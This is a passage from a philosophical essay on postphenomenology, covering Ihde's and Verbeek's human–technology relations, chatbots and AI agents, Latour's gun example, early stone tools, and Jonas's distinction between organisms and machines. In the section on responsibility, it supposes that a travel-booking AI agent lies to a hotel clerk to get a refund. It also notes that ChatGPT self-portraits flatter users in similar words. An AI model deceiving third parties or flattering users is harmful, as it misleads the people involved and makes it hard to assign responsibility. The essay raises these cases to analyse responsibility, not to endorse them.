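Verbeek thinks Ihde's list leaves out technologies that merge with the body. He adds a cyborg relation, (human/technology) → world, in which the slash stands for fusion. His examples include pacemakers, antidepressants and microchips that improve the vision of visually impaired people. He argues that we can distinguish the person's share of an experience from the technology's with glasses but not with an implant, because the person and the implant have become a new entity.

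This is doubtful for the pacemaker. A cardiologist can often see on a heart trace which beats the device triggered, and the patient perceives nothing through it. Being under the skin does not seem to be enough for fusion. *Embodying a translation technology* finds that even the cochlear implant, which sends sound signals to the auditory nerve, "defies easy categorization". Part of it is inside the head, but the wearer can take off the outer part at night and has to learn to make sense of what she hears. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, raises the deeper objection that talk of a cyborg relation seems to assume something purely human that technology only alters afterwards.

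Verbeek's other addition, composite intentionality, is written human → (technology → world). The second arrow represents the directedness that he thinks technologies have of their own. A sound recorder picks up background noise that a listener in the same room would ignore. A radio telescope responds to radiation that no eye can detect, and astronomers look at the image made from it. Verbeek also describes the Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans, who leaves the shutter open for several hours by starlight. Passing animals and ripples on a lake leave no trace in his pictures, which show a landscape that nobody standing there could see.

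These are good descriptions of how instruments select, but the two arrows mean different things. A listener can mistake a fox for a crying child because she takes the sound to be *of* something. The recorder responds to some features of the air and not others, as a sieve responds to a stone's size and not its colour, without taking the sound to be of anything. "Technological intentionality" is a harmless name for this selectivity, as long as nobody concludes that the recorder has aims.

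### An ultrasound scan

Verbeek's best-known case is the ultrasound scan of a pregnant woman. Verbeek (2008) argues in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* that technologies embody morality and help make people the moral subjects they are. Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) set out the details as he later developed them in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*.

In an ultrasound scan, a probe sends sound into a pregnant woman's abdomen, and a machine turns the echoes into a picture. The fetus can look as large as a newborn, though it is much smaller. The picture also leaves out most of the woman's body, so the fetus seems to float, as if it were already a separate individual.

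The person doing the scan measures the fetus and compares the results with what is normal at that age. This makes the fetus a possible patient, because it may turn out to have a condition such as Down's syndrome. If the parents learn that this is likely while an abortion is still possible, they have to choose whether to continue the pregnancy. In Verbeek's terms, they change from expecting parents into deciding parents. Doing nothing is also a choice, because it means continuing the pregnancy. Refusing the scan is a decision too, and one that the couple's grandparents did not have to make.

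The scan also changes the parents' roles. Verbeek wrote of his own family's scan, in a passage quoted by Public Discourse, that it "reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves". The father can see the fetus as well as the mother can, and has a larger part in what happens next. The mother's womb begins to look like an environment that might harm the child. The picture can also make both parents attached to the child earlier, which may make an abortion harder to contemplate, even though the scan's measurements may lead them to consider one.

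The apparent size and separateness of the fetus come from the scanner's picture, but the decision parents face comes from medical knowledge, the law and the services available. A blood test, which produces no picture, can also show that Down's syndrome is likely and present parents with the same decision. In a country that forbids abortion, the same scan would leave them with much less to decide.

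The case still shows that a technology can change which moral questions people face, not only how well they carry out their existing plans. This is a claim about causal dependence, so it does not remove the distinction between the parents and the machine.

### Chatbots and AI agents

A person can have any of Ihde's relations with a chatbot. Someone who tells it about her day treats it as a quasi-other. If she asks it to summarise her lease and then reads the summary as though it were the lease, the relation is hermeneutic. The relation comes close to embodiment when a fluent user dictates a letter through it, thinking only of the person she is writing to. A language model that sorts her email unasked is in a background relation with her.

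Language models add a step to the hermeneutic case. Mykhailov (2025), in his editorial for the collection *Postphenomenology in the Age of AI*, describes a paper in which Soraj Hongladarom and Auriane van der Vaeren treat language models as agents that interpret texts. On their view, a user reads something the model has already interpreted. Verbeek's composite formula can describe this, but a language model responds to what people have written, whereas a thermometer responds to the air. A model's summary of a war therefore depends on the reporters' choices as well as on the model.

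Mykhailov also thinks AI puts the alterity relation "under pressure", because a chatbot may be a quasi-other in a more radical sense than earlier machines were. Unlike a cash machine, which shows every user the same few prompts, a chatbot can respond to a joke.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova et al., 2026) describes how 22 people experienced a chatbot called Day over a month of casual conversation. Half said it had its own agenda. The researchers then showed participants the profiles Day kept of them, its stored memories and the goals programmed into it. All of them revised their view of Day, yet they went on talking about what it "wanted". One woman, who had become friendly with it in Italian, felt she had "lost [her] bestie" when it forgot everything and switched gender. Yun and colleagues found that Day moved, in Ihde's terms, between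 being a quasi-other and a medium that people hardly noticed.

The participants who suspected that Day had an agenda were partly right. It had goals, but the researchers had written them. Ihde's formula for alterity cannot show this because it includes the person using the machine but not the people who built it.

Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, argues that Ihde's list is too short for systems in which a large language model (LLM) writes software while someone is using it. He imagines a woman sketching a garden on a tablet. The system adds a slider that shows the garden in different seasons, and when she draws a pond, it asks whether she wants a water filter. The stylus is an example of embodiment, the slider of the hermeneutic relation, and the question of alterity, while the simulation runs in the background. But the tablet became a garden simulator only as she used it. Rost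 calls the relation in which this happens co-disclosure, and writes it as human ↔ LLM ↔ computer. He thinks this also changes multistability, because the system produces new uses during the conversation, whereas the pen's uses depend on its existing shape.

That is a real difference, but the garden is an invented example and cannot show how people would experience such a system. Rost adds that he does not attribute understanding or intentions to the model.

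An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by opening web pages, running code or making payments. It is harder to classify than a chatbot because the user's relation to it can change during a task. Suppose a man asks an agent to book him a train and a hotel. The agent is a quasi-other while he gives his instructions, and it is in the background while he cooks dinner. When he reads its report, the relation is hermeneutic.

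None of these descriptions covers the agent comparing trains and spending the man's money. Ihde's arrow stands for a person's experience, and the man experiences none of this. Verbeek's composite formula comes nearest because it has an arrow from technology to world, but that arrow stands for detecting or representing something, whereas a payment changes the world. The formulas would need another arrow for action, including actions that nobody is watching.

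A central heating system also acts unwatched, but it can do little except turn a boiler on and off. The AI agents that Yun and colleagues studied are less limited. Ten junior software engineers debugged code with a tool that includes an AI agent, and five senior engineers then reviewed the code and the instructions the juniors had given the tool. Engineers treated such agents as collaborators that seemed to reason and decide. Yun and colleagues call the agent a "quasi-coworker" because it can make decisions about a company's software that nobody at the company has explicitly made.

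### Wellner's reversed arrow

In *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, Galit Wellner (2024) proposes a larger change to the formulas to help regulators prepare for risks that have not appeared yet. The European Union's AI Act shows the need for this, since legislators had to revise the first draft, from April 2021, after ChatGPT came out.

Wellner replaces "technology" with "algorithm" and "world" with "dataset" in Ihde's formulas for human–technology relations, because an AI system works with the world as its data represent it. She then argues that AI's technological intentionality is so strong that the arrow in the formulas now points at the person instead of away. These changes produce a new version of each relation.

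| New relation | Ihde's relation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bodily relations | Embodiment | (I ← algorithm) → dataset | A gate at a border recognises a traveller's face |
| Maximum opacity | Hermeneutic | I ← (algorithm – dataset) | A social network chooses which news someone sees |
| "Her" | Alterity | I ← algorithm (– dataset) | An email program suggests a reply |
| Background collection | Background | (I ←) algorithm → dataset | A company analyses someone's browsing history |

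Her most persuasive evidence concerns maximum opacity. She cites an experiment in which Muhammad Ali and colleagues placed job advertisements on Facebook, all aimed at the same audience. Over 90% of the people who saw the lumber industry advertisements were men. Over 65% of those who saw the janitor advertisements were women, and over 75% were black. A woman who never saw a lumber job couldn't know that one had been on offer. Newspapers also select what they show, but every reader of a newspaper gets the same advertisements and can compare them with a neighbour's.

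Wellner calls the user's position "relegation", meaning a kind of delegation that the system imposes and the user cannot resist. Her own examples suggest that this is too strong. Unlike the traveller at the border, a woman can reject the masculine form of a Hebrew word when WhatsApp suggests it, although having to do so every time is tiresome.

The reversed arrow also stands for several things. In Ihde's formulas, an arrow always meant a person's directedness towards something. At the border gate, Wellner's left arrow represents the algorithm's power over the traveller, and her right arrow represents data going back into the dataset. A turnstile also has power over the people it keeps out, even though it uses no AI. The traveller is still looking at the gate, so there should also be an arrow from the traveller to the gate. Wellner agrees that the person need not be passive, and a double arrow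 like Rost's would have shown this better.

After mentioning public letters warning that AI might endanger humanity, Wellner adds in a footnote that AI, because of its technological intentionality, might be a risk "in and of itself", and not only a mediator of some external risk. As a postphenomenologist, she evidently sees no conflict between the view that people and technologies shape each other and the idea that AI could itself be a source of danger.

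However, she does not argue for the remark, and technological intentionality alone cannot support it. Even a thermometer has technological intentionality in Verbeek's sense, and people do not fear thermometers. If some AI systems are dangerous in themselves, this must depend on what they can do, which neither Ihde's arrow nor Wellner's was designed to represent. Most of the harms she then discusses, such as discrimination and surveillance, involve companies or governments using AI on other people.

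### A person with a gun

Mediation theory has so far described how technologies influence what people do. Bruno Latour goes further and questions who is acting. He rejects both the slogan that guns kill people and the reply that people kill people.

Arzroomchilar and Novotný explain Latour's view with the example of a man who wants revenge. The man has a "program of action", which is to get back at his enemy. The gun's program is to shoot, but not at anyone in particular. When the man picks up the gun, their programs combine into a third, to kill this enemy, which neither the man nor the gun had before. "You are different with a gun in your hand", Latour writes, and the gun is different as well. He therefore considers the actor to be the man and the gun together, not either one alone.

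Verbeek adopts much of Latour's account. According to a passage quoted in Redaelli's *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility*, Latour describes people and things as an outside analyst would, while Verbeek starts from the person in the situation. Both think that moral agency belongs to combinations of people and technologies. A moral agent needs intentions and some freedom, and Verbeek argues that both are spread across the combination. Even people are free only to a degree, and artefacts can have effects that nobody planned. For example, energy-saving light bulbs were supposed to reduce electricity use, but people began to light gardens they had previously left dark, and consumption rose.

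Arzroomchilar and Novotný object that this confuses an action with the conditions that make it possible. When someone admires a view through binoculars, the person is looking, not the binoculars. Unlike the light bulbs, people could have foreseen what would happen and taken precautions.

They also point out that the argument applies to natural objects as well as artefacts. If a woman kills a man she hates with a sharp stone she finds on the ground, the stone contributes as much as a gun would have. Branches in a forest make a walker change direction. If influencing what people do is enough for a share in moral agency, stones and branches have a share too. Finally, they object that Verbeek's account provides no way to distinguish a knife from a self-driving car, which has to respond to situations its makers did not foresee.

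Verbeek attributes agency to the combination of people and technologies, and he has said it is a misreading to think he gives technologies by themselves the kind of agency people have. Arzroomchilar and Novotný answer that he then has no way to distinguish the human part of the combination from the rest.

He could separate the question of what caused the death from the question of who has to answer for it. A complete account of the cause includes the gun, but only the man can understand the accusation, give his reasons or be sorry. Latour's example does not give the gun any of these abilities, so it supports the claim that the gun helped cause the death, but not that it shares the guilt.

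A follower of Latour might reply, correctly, that attention to the gun makes responsibility clearer because it leads to the people who made and sold it. This need not excuse the man, since a dealer who sold him the gun illegally can be guilty without making him less so. But the dealer is a person, and we find him by asking what each party knew and did. We are less likely to ask this if we have already decided that the actor was a man-with-a-gun.

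AI agents make the question of responsibility more pressing. Unlike a gun left in a drawer, an agent booking a man's trip keeps choosing its own steps after he has gone to cook dinner. Suppose it lies to a hotel clerk to get a refund. The man neither intended the lie nor knew about it, and perhaps nobody at the company that built the agent did either. It may be true that the man and the agent caused the loss together, but the hotel still would not know whom to ask for its money.

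Yun and colleagues suggest that software teams review an engineer's instructions to the AI alongside the code it produced, so reviewers can see what the engineer asked for and what the agent added. This helps assign responsibility because it separates the contributions that Latour would combine.

### Who owns the technology

Critics also commonly complain that postphenomenologists look so closely at one person using one device that they overlook power. Longo and Kudina (2026) list several of these critics in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. David Kaplan warned that the approach may be "naïve to power" unless it takes account of political economy and history. Andrew Feenberg wanted to make "human" plural in the formula so that it could describe groups.

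Some laws require a woman to have an ultrasound scan and be shown the pictures before she can end a pregnancy. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* argues that such laws force women to become moral spectators and to see the fetus as a being for whom they are responsible. The machine and the pictures are the same as in a scan she has chosen, but here legislators have decided she must look because they expect the pictures to affect her. Verbeek's theory explains how the pictures could do that, but his formula leaves out the legislature.

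Rosenberger largely accepts the criticism. He says that postphenomenology has no account of democracy, rights or capitalism and has to borrow one, but he thinks it can then contribute something of its own. In his work on benches, for example, political theory can explain why a city wants homeless people to leave, and the idea of multistability explains how an armrest helps make them leave. He also suggests that when one use of a technology is dominant, we should ask for whom it is dominant and over whom.

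Longo and Kudina think that even a private conversation with a chatbot is political, and they support this with the self-portraits that people ask ChatGPT to write. Users are often pleased at first to feel recognised, but then notice that something is wrong. One blogger found that his portrait "sounded like me without being about me". People also post their portraits online and compare them, and one Reddit user remarked that someone's portrait fitted "basically everyone on Reddit". Longo and Kudina conclude that people judge such systems together, in public, without needing to see the code. They also mention drivers who have learned to exploit Uber's surge pricing without ever seeing its algorithm.

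These examples come mostly from blog posts and online discussions, but they do counter the charge that using a chatbot is a purely individual matter. They do less to counter the charge about ownership. The Reddit users can find out together that the chatbot flatters everyone in much the same words, but only OpenAI can change the model. Uber can alter its pricing as soon as it notices what the drivers are doing. Longo and Kudina show that people without power can still understand a system and sometimes outwit it. To explain why the company keeps final control, they would need an account of property and of the law that protects it, which Rosenberger says the approach lacks.

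## Whether humans existed before technology

Postphenomenologists hold that people and technologies shape each other, so neither is fully formed before the relation. In *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, Marco Pavanini argues that Verbeek's cyborg relation, in which a person and an implant fuse, contradicts this view. Verbeek writes that intentionality belonged to "the realm of the exclusively human" until recent technology began to interfere with human nature. If so, a purely human being existed before the implant changed it. Pavanini also questions how new these technologies are, since a traditional herbal infusion alters a person's body and mood, as an antidepressant does.

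Verbeek could reply that he is talking about individual lives. Whatever tools her distant ancestors used, the woman with the pacemaker had a heartbeat long before she had the device. The objection therefore counts against the phrase "exclusively human" more than against the cyborg relation.

Ihde accepted that no known people has lived without technology, but he thought we could imagine one living in a safe, stable garden and eating foods such as nuts and fish. Pavanini asks how they would crack the nuts and catch the fish. He thinks this thought experiment was bound to fail, because without tools our ancestors' hands and jaws would have evolved differently and the creatures in the garden would not be human. He calls the idea of humans without technology contradictory.

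It is too strong to say that "a human without technology" is a contradiction. A newborn baby is human before anyone wraps her in a blanket. She has inherited a body from thousands of generations of tool users, and she will not live long unless somebody looks after her, but neither fact makes the description contradictory.

Pavanini defends constitutive technicity, the thesis that technology helped make humans what they are rather than being added to already finished human beings. He takes it mainly from Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk, but related ideas are older.

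### From Plessner to Sloterdijk

The German philosopher and zoologist Helmuth Plessner argued in *Levels of Organic Life and the Human* (1928) that human beings are artificial by nature. A hungry dog looks for food, but a hungry woman also knows that she is hungry, as if she could observe herself from outside, and has to decide whether to eat now, fast or wait for her guests. Plessner called this position "excentric". Since her body does not settle how she should live, she needs customs, clothes and tools to give her life structure, a need he called "natural artificiality".

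Plessner thought that even a very strong animal would need tools if it could stand back from itself in this way, so tools do not merely compensate for a weak body. He also thought that artefacts have to become independent of the people who make them. The inventor of the hammer did not invent the hardness that makes it useful. So his reason for thinking that people need artefacts does not blur the difference between people and artefacts. He also explained technology by human nature, whereas constitutive technicity explains human nature partly by technology.

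The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan came closer to the later thesis in *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65). He thought human evolution began with the feet. Once our ancestors walked upright, their hands were free to carry and make things. The hands took over grasping from the jaws, so the face could shrink and the skull had room for a larger brain. In his view, the earliest stone tools changed about as slowly as the skeleton did, almost as if they were part of the animal. Later, people transferred more and more of the body's work to things outside it, such as muscular effort to machines and memory to writing. He called this exteriorisation.

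His order of events has held up fairly well. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews what archaeologists know about how tools and bodies changed together. Some hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) left footprints of upright walking at Laetoli in Tanzania 3.66 million years ago, before the oldest known stone tools. Key also conjectures that carrying sharp stones might have favoured upright walking.

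Stiegler objected to the word "exteriorisation" because it suggests that a complete human interior existed first and then moved outwards. In the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994), he argued this through a myth from Plato's *Protagoras*. The gods tell the brothers Prometheus and Epimetheus to share out abilities among the animals. Epimetheus gives some animals speed and others claws or thick fur, but has nothing left for humans. To save them, Prometheus steals fire and skill in the crafts from the gods. Stiegler takes the story to mean that humans have no original nature and that tools do not repair a nature that was once whole.

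The myth does not fit this reading perfectly. In Plato's version, human beings already exist, naked and unarmed, when Prometheus finds them. Fire and crafts are also not enough, because people who gather in cities wrong one another until Zeus sends them justice and a sense of shame.

Stiegler's claim about memory is easier to check. An animal inherits its parents' genes and stores its own experience in its nervous system, but that experience is lost when the animal dies. A stone hand-axe outlasts its maker, and anyone who finds it can learn something from its shape, even if they are not related to the maker. Artefacts therefore carry a memory that is neither genetic nor individual, and Stiegler called the process by which it accumulates "epiphylogenesis". Pavanini explains how this inheritance could also change bodies. For example, if every child has to learn to use tools, evolution will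 favour brains that learn well over brains with fixed habits.

But an artefact carries less of this memory than Stiegler suggests. Key cites a finding by Thomas Morgan and colleagues that people learn to make stone tools better when someone teaches them, particularly in words. Speech and imitation can also pass on experience without any artefact, as when a young songbird learns the local song from its neighbours. A tradition can begin with a single tool, but accumulation takes longer to show. Key cites evidence that hominins depended on accumulated knowledge by about 600,000 years ago, long after the first stone tools.

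Sloterdijk, a German philosopher, thinks that our ancestors used technology to keep danger at a distance. Someone who throws a stone at a leopard does not have to fight it with her bare hands. Fires and shelters protected people from some of the pressures that act on wild animals, and those who did well "in internal conditions" had more descendants. He compares this with the domestication of sheep, except that humans built their own enclosure.

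Throwing shows how hard such a history is to confirm. Chimpanzees throw underarm and aim badly. A shoulder suited to hard overarm throwing appears with *Homo erectus*, which emerged nearly two million years ago, but the oldest wooden spears Key mentions are only about 400,000 years old. Earlier spears may have rotted away, and unshaped sticks and stones would be even harder to recognise as weapons.

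### Stones, hands and cooking

In 2011, archaeologists surveying west of Lake Turkana in Kenya found worked stones at a site called Lomekwi 3. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*, reported 19 stones from the ancient layer and 130 from the surface and the slope. The makers had struck flakes off larger stones and used stones for pounding. At 3.3 million years old, these tools would be 700,000 years older than the Oldowan, the earliest type of stone tool known until then.

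They would also be older than our genus. Boston University's *Joshua Robinson co-author on a Nature article* (2025) describes *Homo* fossils from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia, that are 2.78 and 2.59 million years old. Pavanini concludes from dates like these that technology is older than humans.

The date of the Lomekwi tools is disputed. Domínguez-Rodrigo and Alcalá (2016), in *3.3-Million-Year-Old Stone Tools and Butchery Traces?*, argue that the stones might have come from the slope above and worked into the older sediment. They add that the volcanic ash used to date the tools does not occur in the section at the site itself. They expect that some hominin made tools before the Oldowan, but they want better proof. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues (2019) responded in *Reply to Domínguez-Rodrigo and Alcalá: Interpretation Without Accurate Evidence Is Fantasy*. *What is 'in situ'?* (Archer, Aldeias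 and McPherron, 2020) is another reply to the original report.

Without the Lomekwi tools, the argument from dates is much weaker. Key puts the oldest Oldowan tools, from Nyayanga in Kenya, at about 2.9 million years old, only slightly older than the earliest known *Homo*. A single older *Homo* fossil could show that *Homo* came before the tools. Tools clearly came first if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, since our species is only about 300,000 years old.

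Even if tools certainly came before humans, that would not show that they caused humans to evolve. Nobody knows who made the Lomekwi tools, and Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya* reports that the site has produced no hominin fossils. At Nyayanga, the teeth found with the tools belong to *Paranthropus*, a large-jawed relative that died out without becoming human. Using tools is not enough to make an animal human, since chimpanzees also crack nuts with stones. *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* considers it probable that the ancestor we share with them, six to eight million years ago, also used stones that it had not shaped.

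A defender of constitutive technicity can answer that what matters is how far our ancestors came to rely on tools. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* offers some evidence of lasting reliance. It finds no real break in African toolmaking between about 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago, which suggests that tools were usually worth making. Natural selection needs that sort of persistence to change bodies, but the stone tools cannot show that bodies did change in response.

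Key thinks hands provide some of the best early evidence of such a change. In experiments, people with stronger grips and longer fingers cut more efficiently with stone flakes, so hominins with such hands could have had an advantage. But our long thumb, which lets us hold a flake firmly against the fingers, probably goes back to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, so tools may have made it more useful without producing it.

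Another feature of the hand is a small projection of bone that steadies the joint at the base of the middle finger's palm bone. It appears in a *Homo erectus* fossil that is 1.42 million years old, about 300,000 years younger than the first hand-axes. Using heavy hand-axes may have favoured people who had this projection, or people may have been able to use hand-axes only because they already had it. Key calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

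The evidence from food has similar gaps. Experiments by Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman showed that cutting and pounding food with stone tools greatly reduces the work of chewing. That could explain why teeth became smaller in *Homo*, although *Paranthropus* seems to have made tools and kept its enormous teeth. The gut became smaller about two million years ago, but convincing evidence of cooking begins only about 780,000 years ago. Either people had other sources of better food before they cooked, or they were cooking long before the earliest hearths archaeologists can identify.

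The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that people today could not survive on raw food alone. If he is right, this is better evidence of technology's influence than an old hearth would be, because it suggests that our bodies have lost an ability our ancestors had, though it does not show when they lost it.

The clearest cases are much more recent. Several populations that took up herding evolved the ability to digest milk as adults, and geneticists can identify the variants responsible. They cannot do the same for early toolmakers, because there is hardly any DNA from the African Stone Age. Brain scans cannot make up for the missing DNA. Key describes a study in which people's brains changed as they learned to make stone tools, but their children would not inherit those changes.

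The genetic evidence shows that at least one technology, herding, has changed human biology. The evidence from hands, teeth and guts makes it likely that technology influenced our biology earlier, while the tools at Lomekwi and the chimpanzees' stones show only that hominins and other apes used tools. This evidence is enough to reject the idea that humans were fully formed before they began using tools, but it does not establish how much of human nature we owe to technology.

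### What shared evolution proves

Someone might go further and argue as follows:

1. Technology shaped human evolution.
2. Whatever shaped the evolution of a species is not separate from it.
3. AI is a technology.
4. Therefore human beings are not separate from AI.

Malaria is a counterexample to the second premise. When farmers in parts of West Africa cleared forest for crops, mosquitoes multiplied and malaria spread. The sickle-cell gene variant then became more common because one copy protects against malaria, although inheriting two copies causes sickle-cell disease. The parasite has shaped human blood, but nobody concludes that it is part of us, or that it is less dangerous because we evolved with it. Nobody concludes this about the leopards that hunted our ancestors either.

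People and tools can need each other and still be distinct, as a landlord and a tenant are. A defender could point out that people make and need tools but do not need malaria, and that difference is real, but it does not make people and tools one thing. Constitutive technicity even requires them to be distinct, since a flint can favour one sort of hand over another only if the two are different things.

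The argument also moves from technology in general to one particular technology. Even if people need technology, they do not need every technology, and some technologies can kill them. Drivers used leaded petrol for most of the twentieth century, and giving it up did not make them any less human. Our bodies also have not had time to adapt to AI. Hominins had millions of years to adapt to stone tools, whereas most chatbot users were born before chatbots existed.

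Pavanini says that technology's role in making humans what they are gives no reason to welcome every new device, and that people should judge each one in its context. Stiegler compared technology to a drug that can be both a remedy and a poison, since it can give people abilities and also take them away.

### Feeling diminished by AI

Freud thought that science had injured human vanity three times. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that people do not fully control their own minds. The German philosopher Gerhard Vollmer added computers to the list, because they can do things people had considered uniquely human. Pavanini argues that AI can make people feel diminished only if they think that technology played no part in forming their central abilities. He finds the same assumption in some writers who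 insist that computers will never equal human thought.

This probably explains some of the discomfort. A mathematician who credits his proofs to unaided thought may feel robbed when a machine produces one. He may feel less robbed if he remembers that his own proofs depended on notation and paper.

But the word "only" makes the claim too strong. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became the best human player, there would still be an opponent that nobody could beat. He can hardly have thought that his skill owed nothing to technology, since people play Go on a manufactured board and study written records of old games. The comparison with a stronger player troubled him. A violinist may feel the same when she hears a much better violinist, although both know that they need violins.

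Pavanini supports his claim by interpreting philosophers and cites no evidence about how people feel. A survey could test it by asking people how much they think their abilities depend on tools and how they feel when an AI system outperforms them. If he is right, those who think their abilities depend most on tools should feel hardly diminished.

He also connects wounded vanity with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in AI experiments and warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Some signatories may have had their pride hurt, but the letter warns about what such systems might do, and a person with no vanity could still worry about being replaced.

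## Organisms and machines

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Heidegger, used phenomenology to defend the division between organisms and machines. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that the two differ in kind because things can go well or badly for an organism itself. According to *Life at the Margins of Matter* (2026), a central aim of his philosophical biology was to restore the distinction between organic and inorganic matter.

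Jonas drew the line between organisms and machines partly by giving up the one between humans and other animals. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo explains how Jonas used Darwin in his review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*. A materialist may conclude that if people evolved from other animals, people are mechanisms too. Jonas reversed the inference. People know from their own lives that they strive for things and enjoy them, so if they are continuous with other organisms, those organisms must have some of this inner life.

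### Why things matter to a sparrow

A bronze statue of a sparrow lasts by keeping its metal. A living sparrow lasts by replacing the matter in its body, turning seeds into muscle and feathers and getting rid of the waste. It doesn't depend on any particular batch of matter, but it always needs some, and it dies if the exchange stops. Jonas called this combination needful freedom. His argument is roughly as follows:

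1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings.
2. It therefore needs certain things and may fail to get them.
3. So some things are good or bad for the organism itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them.
4. A machine does not keep itself in existence by what it does.
5. Therefore nothing is good or bad for the machine itself, and any goals it has come from the people who built it or use it.

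Like Aristotle, Jonas looks for something internal to a thing, but he adds that the thing can fail. Vogel suggested that a shopping mall might have a good of its own, but he didn't explain why anything should matter to it. Jonas does explain why things can matter to something, but by his test the mall has no good of its own, because builders put it up and cleaners maintained it.

Jonas thought that animals have more at stake than plants, or at least more kinds of thing at stake. An oak takes in water where it stands, but a fox has to cross a field to reach a rabbit. The fox needs perception and movement to cover the distance, and emotion to keep wanting the rabbit until it catches it. Jonas doubted that this made the fox better off than the oak, since more can go wrong for the fox.

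A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger when the battery runs low does not refute the fourth premise, because the electricity only moves its parts and does not rebuild them. If the robot misses the charger, it stays intact until someone finds it, whereas a sparrow that finds no food starts to decay. The contrast isn't perfect, since tardigrades (microscopic animals that live in moss) can dry out and revive years later, but a tardigrade, unlike the robot, built its own body.

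A candle flame is a harder case. It keeps its shape while its matter constantly changes, and its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Yet nobody thinks a draught is bad *for* the flame, so turnover of matter cannot be enough to give a thing a stake in what happens.

Animals also value things other than their own survival. A Pacific salmon, for example, swims upriver, spawns and dies. Di Paolo finds Jonas's argument sound for metabolism, but thinks Jonas relies only on intuition when he moves on to animals, and asks whether sex and the care of offspring get their value from metabolism. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, also criticises Jonas for leaving out reproduction, and for applying the word "freedom" to organisms in general. If some values do not come from metabolism, a machine might have values without metabolising, a possibility Di Paolo leaves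 open.

Other critics think Jonas projected human experience onto bacteria. He held that only a living being can recognise life, because it knows from inside what need is like. Dave Ward and Mario Villalobos objected in 2016 that this is no basis for a scientific claim about all organisms. Sigurd Hverven and Thomas Netland replied that, for Jonas, people first recognise inner life in the other living bodies they meet, rather than starting from a private inner life and guessing that others have one too.

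This is a fair account of how a child comes to see that a dog is in pain, but nobody encounters a bacterium that way. Jonas's argument is safer where it doesn't assume an inner life. We can check that a bacterium falls apart without food and that a vacuum cleaner does not.

### A bacterium and some sugar

Enactivists tried to make Jonas's argument more exact. They hold that a mind is something an organism does as it deals with its surroundings, rather than a picture of the world inside its head. The approach goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living cell as a network of processes that produces itself. Reactions inside the cell make the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that the reactions need.

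Varela generalised this into a definition of autonomy. In his sense, a system is autonomous if every process in it depends on some other process in it and helps to make another possible. The definition does not refer to cells or chemistry, and enactivists have applied it to immune systems, habits and social interactions. It may even fit the candle flame, since the heat releases fuel, which burns and produces more heat.

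In 2005 Di Paolo argued that a self-producing network is not enough to explain why anything matters to an organism. Such a network either continues or stops. If a bacterium were only such a network, it would have no reason to swim towards sugar while it still had enough to keep going. Real bacteria do, so he added a condition he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can register whether it is moving towards or away from breakdown and change what it does accordingly. A flame is not adaptive because it does nothing to counter a draught.

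Enactivists say that sugar has meaning for an adaptive bacterium, and they call the activity that gives it this meaning sense-making. The philosopher Evan Thompson concludes that "wherever there is life there is mind", though he denies that simple organisms such as bacteria are conscious. The word "mind" means less here than it usually does, because the argument rests only on the claims that food is good for the bacterium and that the bacterium's behaviour depends on this.

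Varela's definition does not mention chemistry, so it does not rule out an autonomous machine, but it is easy to apply too generously. A chatbot does not become autonomous just because customers pay for its answers and the company spends the money on its electricity. The answers do help to sustain the system that produces them, but only through customers, engineers and a bank account, so if anything here is autonomous, it is the business. A dairy cow's milk pays for her feed in the same way, but the processes inside her body also sustain one another, and the chatbot has no comparable internal processes.

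### Haraway's three boundaries

*A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 2016), first published in 1985, calls the relation between organism and machine in Western science and politics a "border war". Haraway describes the essay as an ironic political myth, so it should not be read as a proof. Its central figure is the cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism, and she claims that by the late twentieth century everyone had become one.

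She argues that three boundaries have broken down. The first is between humans and animals, which she thinks neither language nor tool use convincingly separates. The second is between organisms and machines. Older machines could not move, design or govern themselves, but newer ones have made it unclear what develops by itself and what somebody designed. "Our machines are disturbingly lively," she writes, "and we ourselves frighteningly inert." She treats the third boundary, between the physical and the non-physical, as part of the second. Electronic devices have become so small, and depend so much on invisible signals, that people hardly notice them as physical objects.

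Jonas could accept what Haraway says about animals, since he also thought evolution had connected them with us. Her examples of what machines can do are good evidence that behaviour no longer neatly separates organisms from machines. But they don't challenge Jonas's criterion, which is whether a thing has needs, because a lively machine may need nothing.

Her better challenge is political. She wants people to take responsibility for how they draw these boundaries. She observes that engineers admire their machines as clean and light, while women in Asia do the fine handwork of making the chips. Anyone who compares "the machine" with "the organism" can easily forget those women, which is an example of what Plumwood calls backgrounding.

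Haraway also sees danger in a blurred boundary. She calls cyborgs the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, and mentions cruise missiles. From one point of view, she writes, a cyborg world means a final grid of control over the planet, and from another it means people no longer fear their kinship with animals and machines. She asks readers to keep both in mind.

### Machines of the last century

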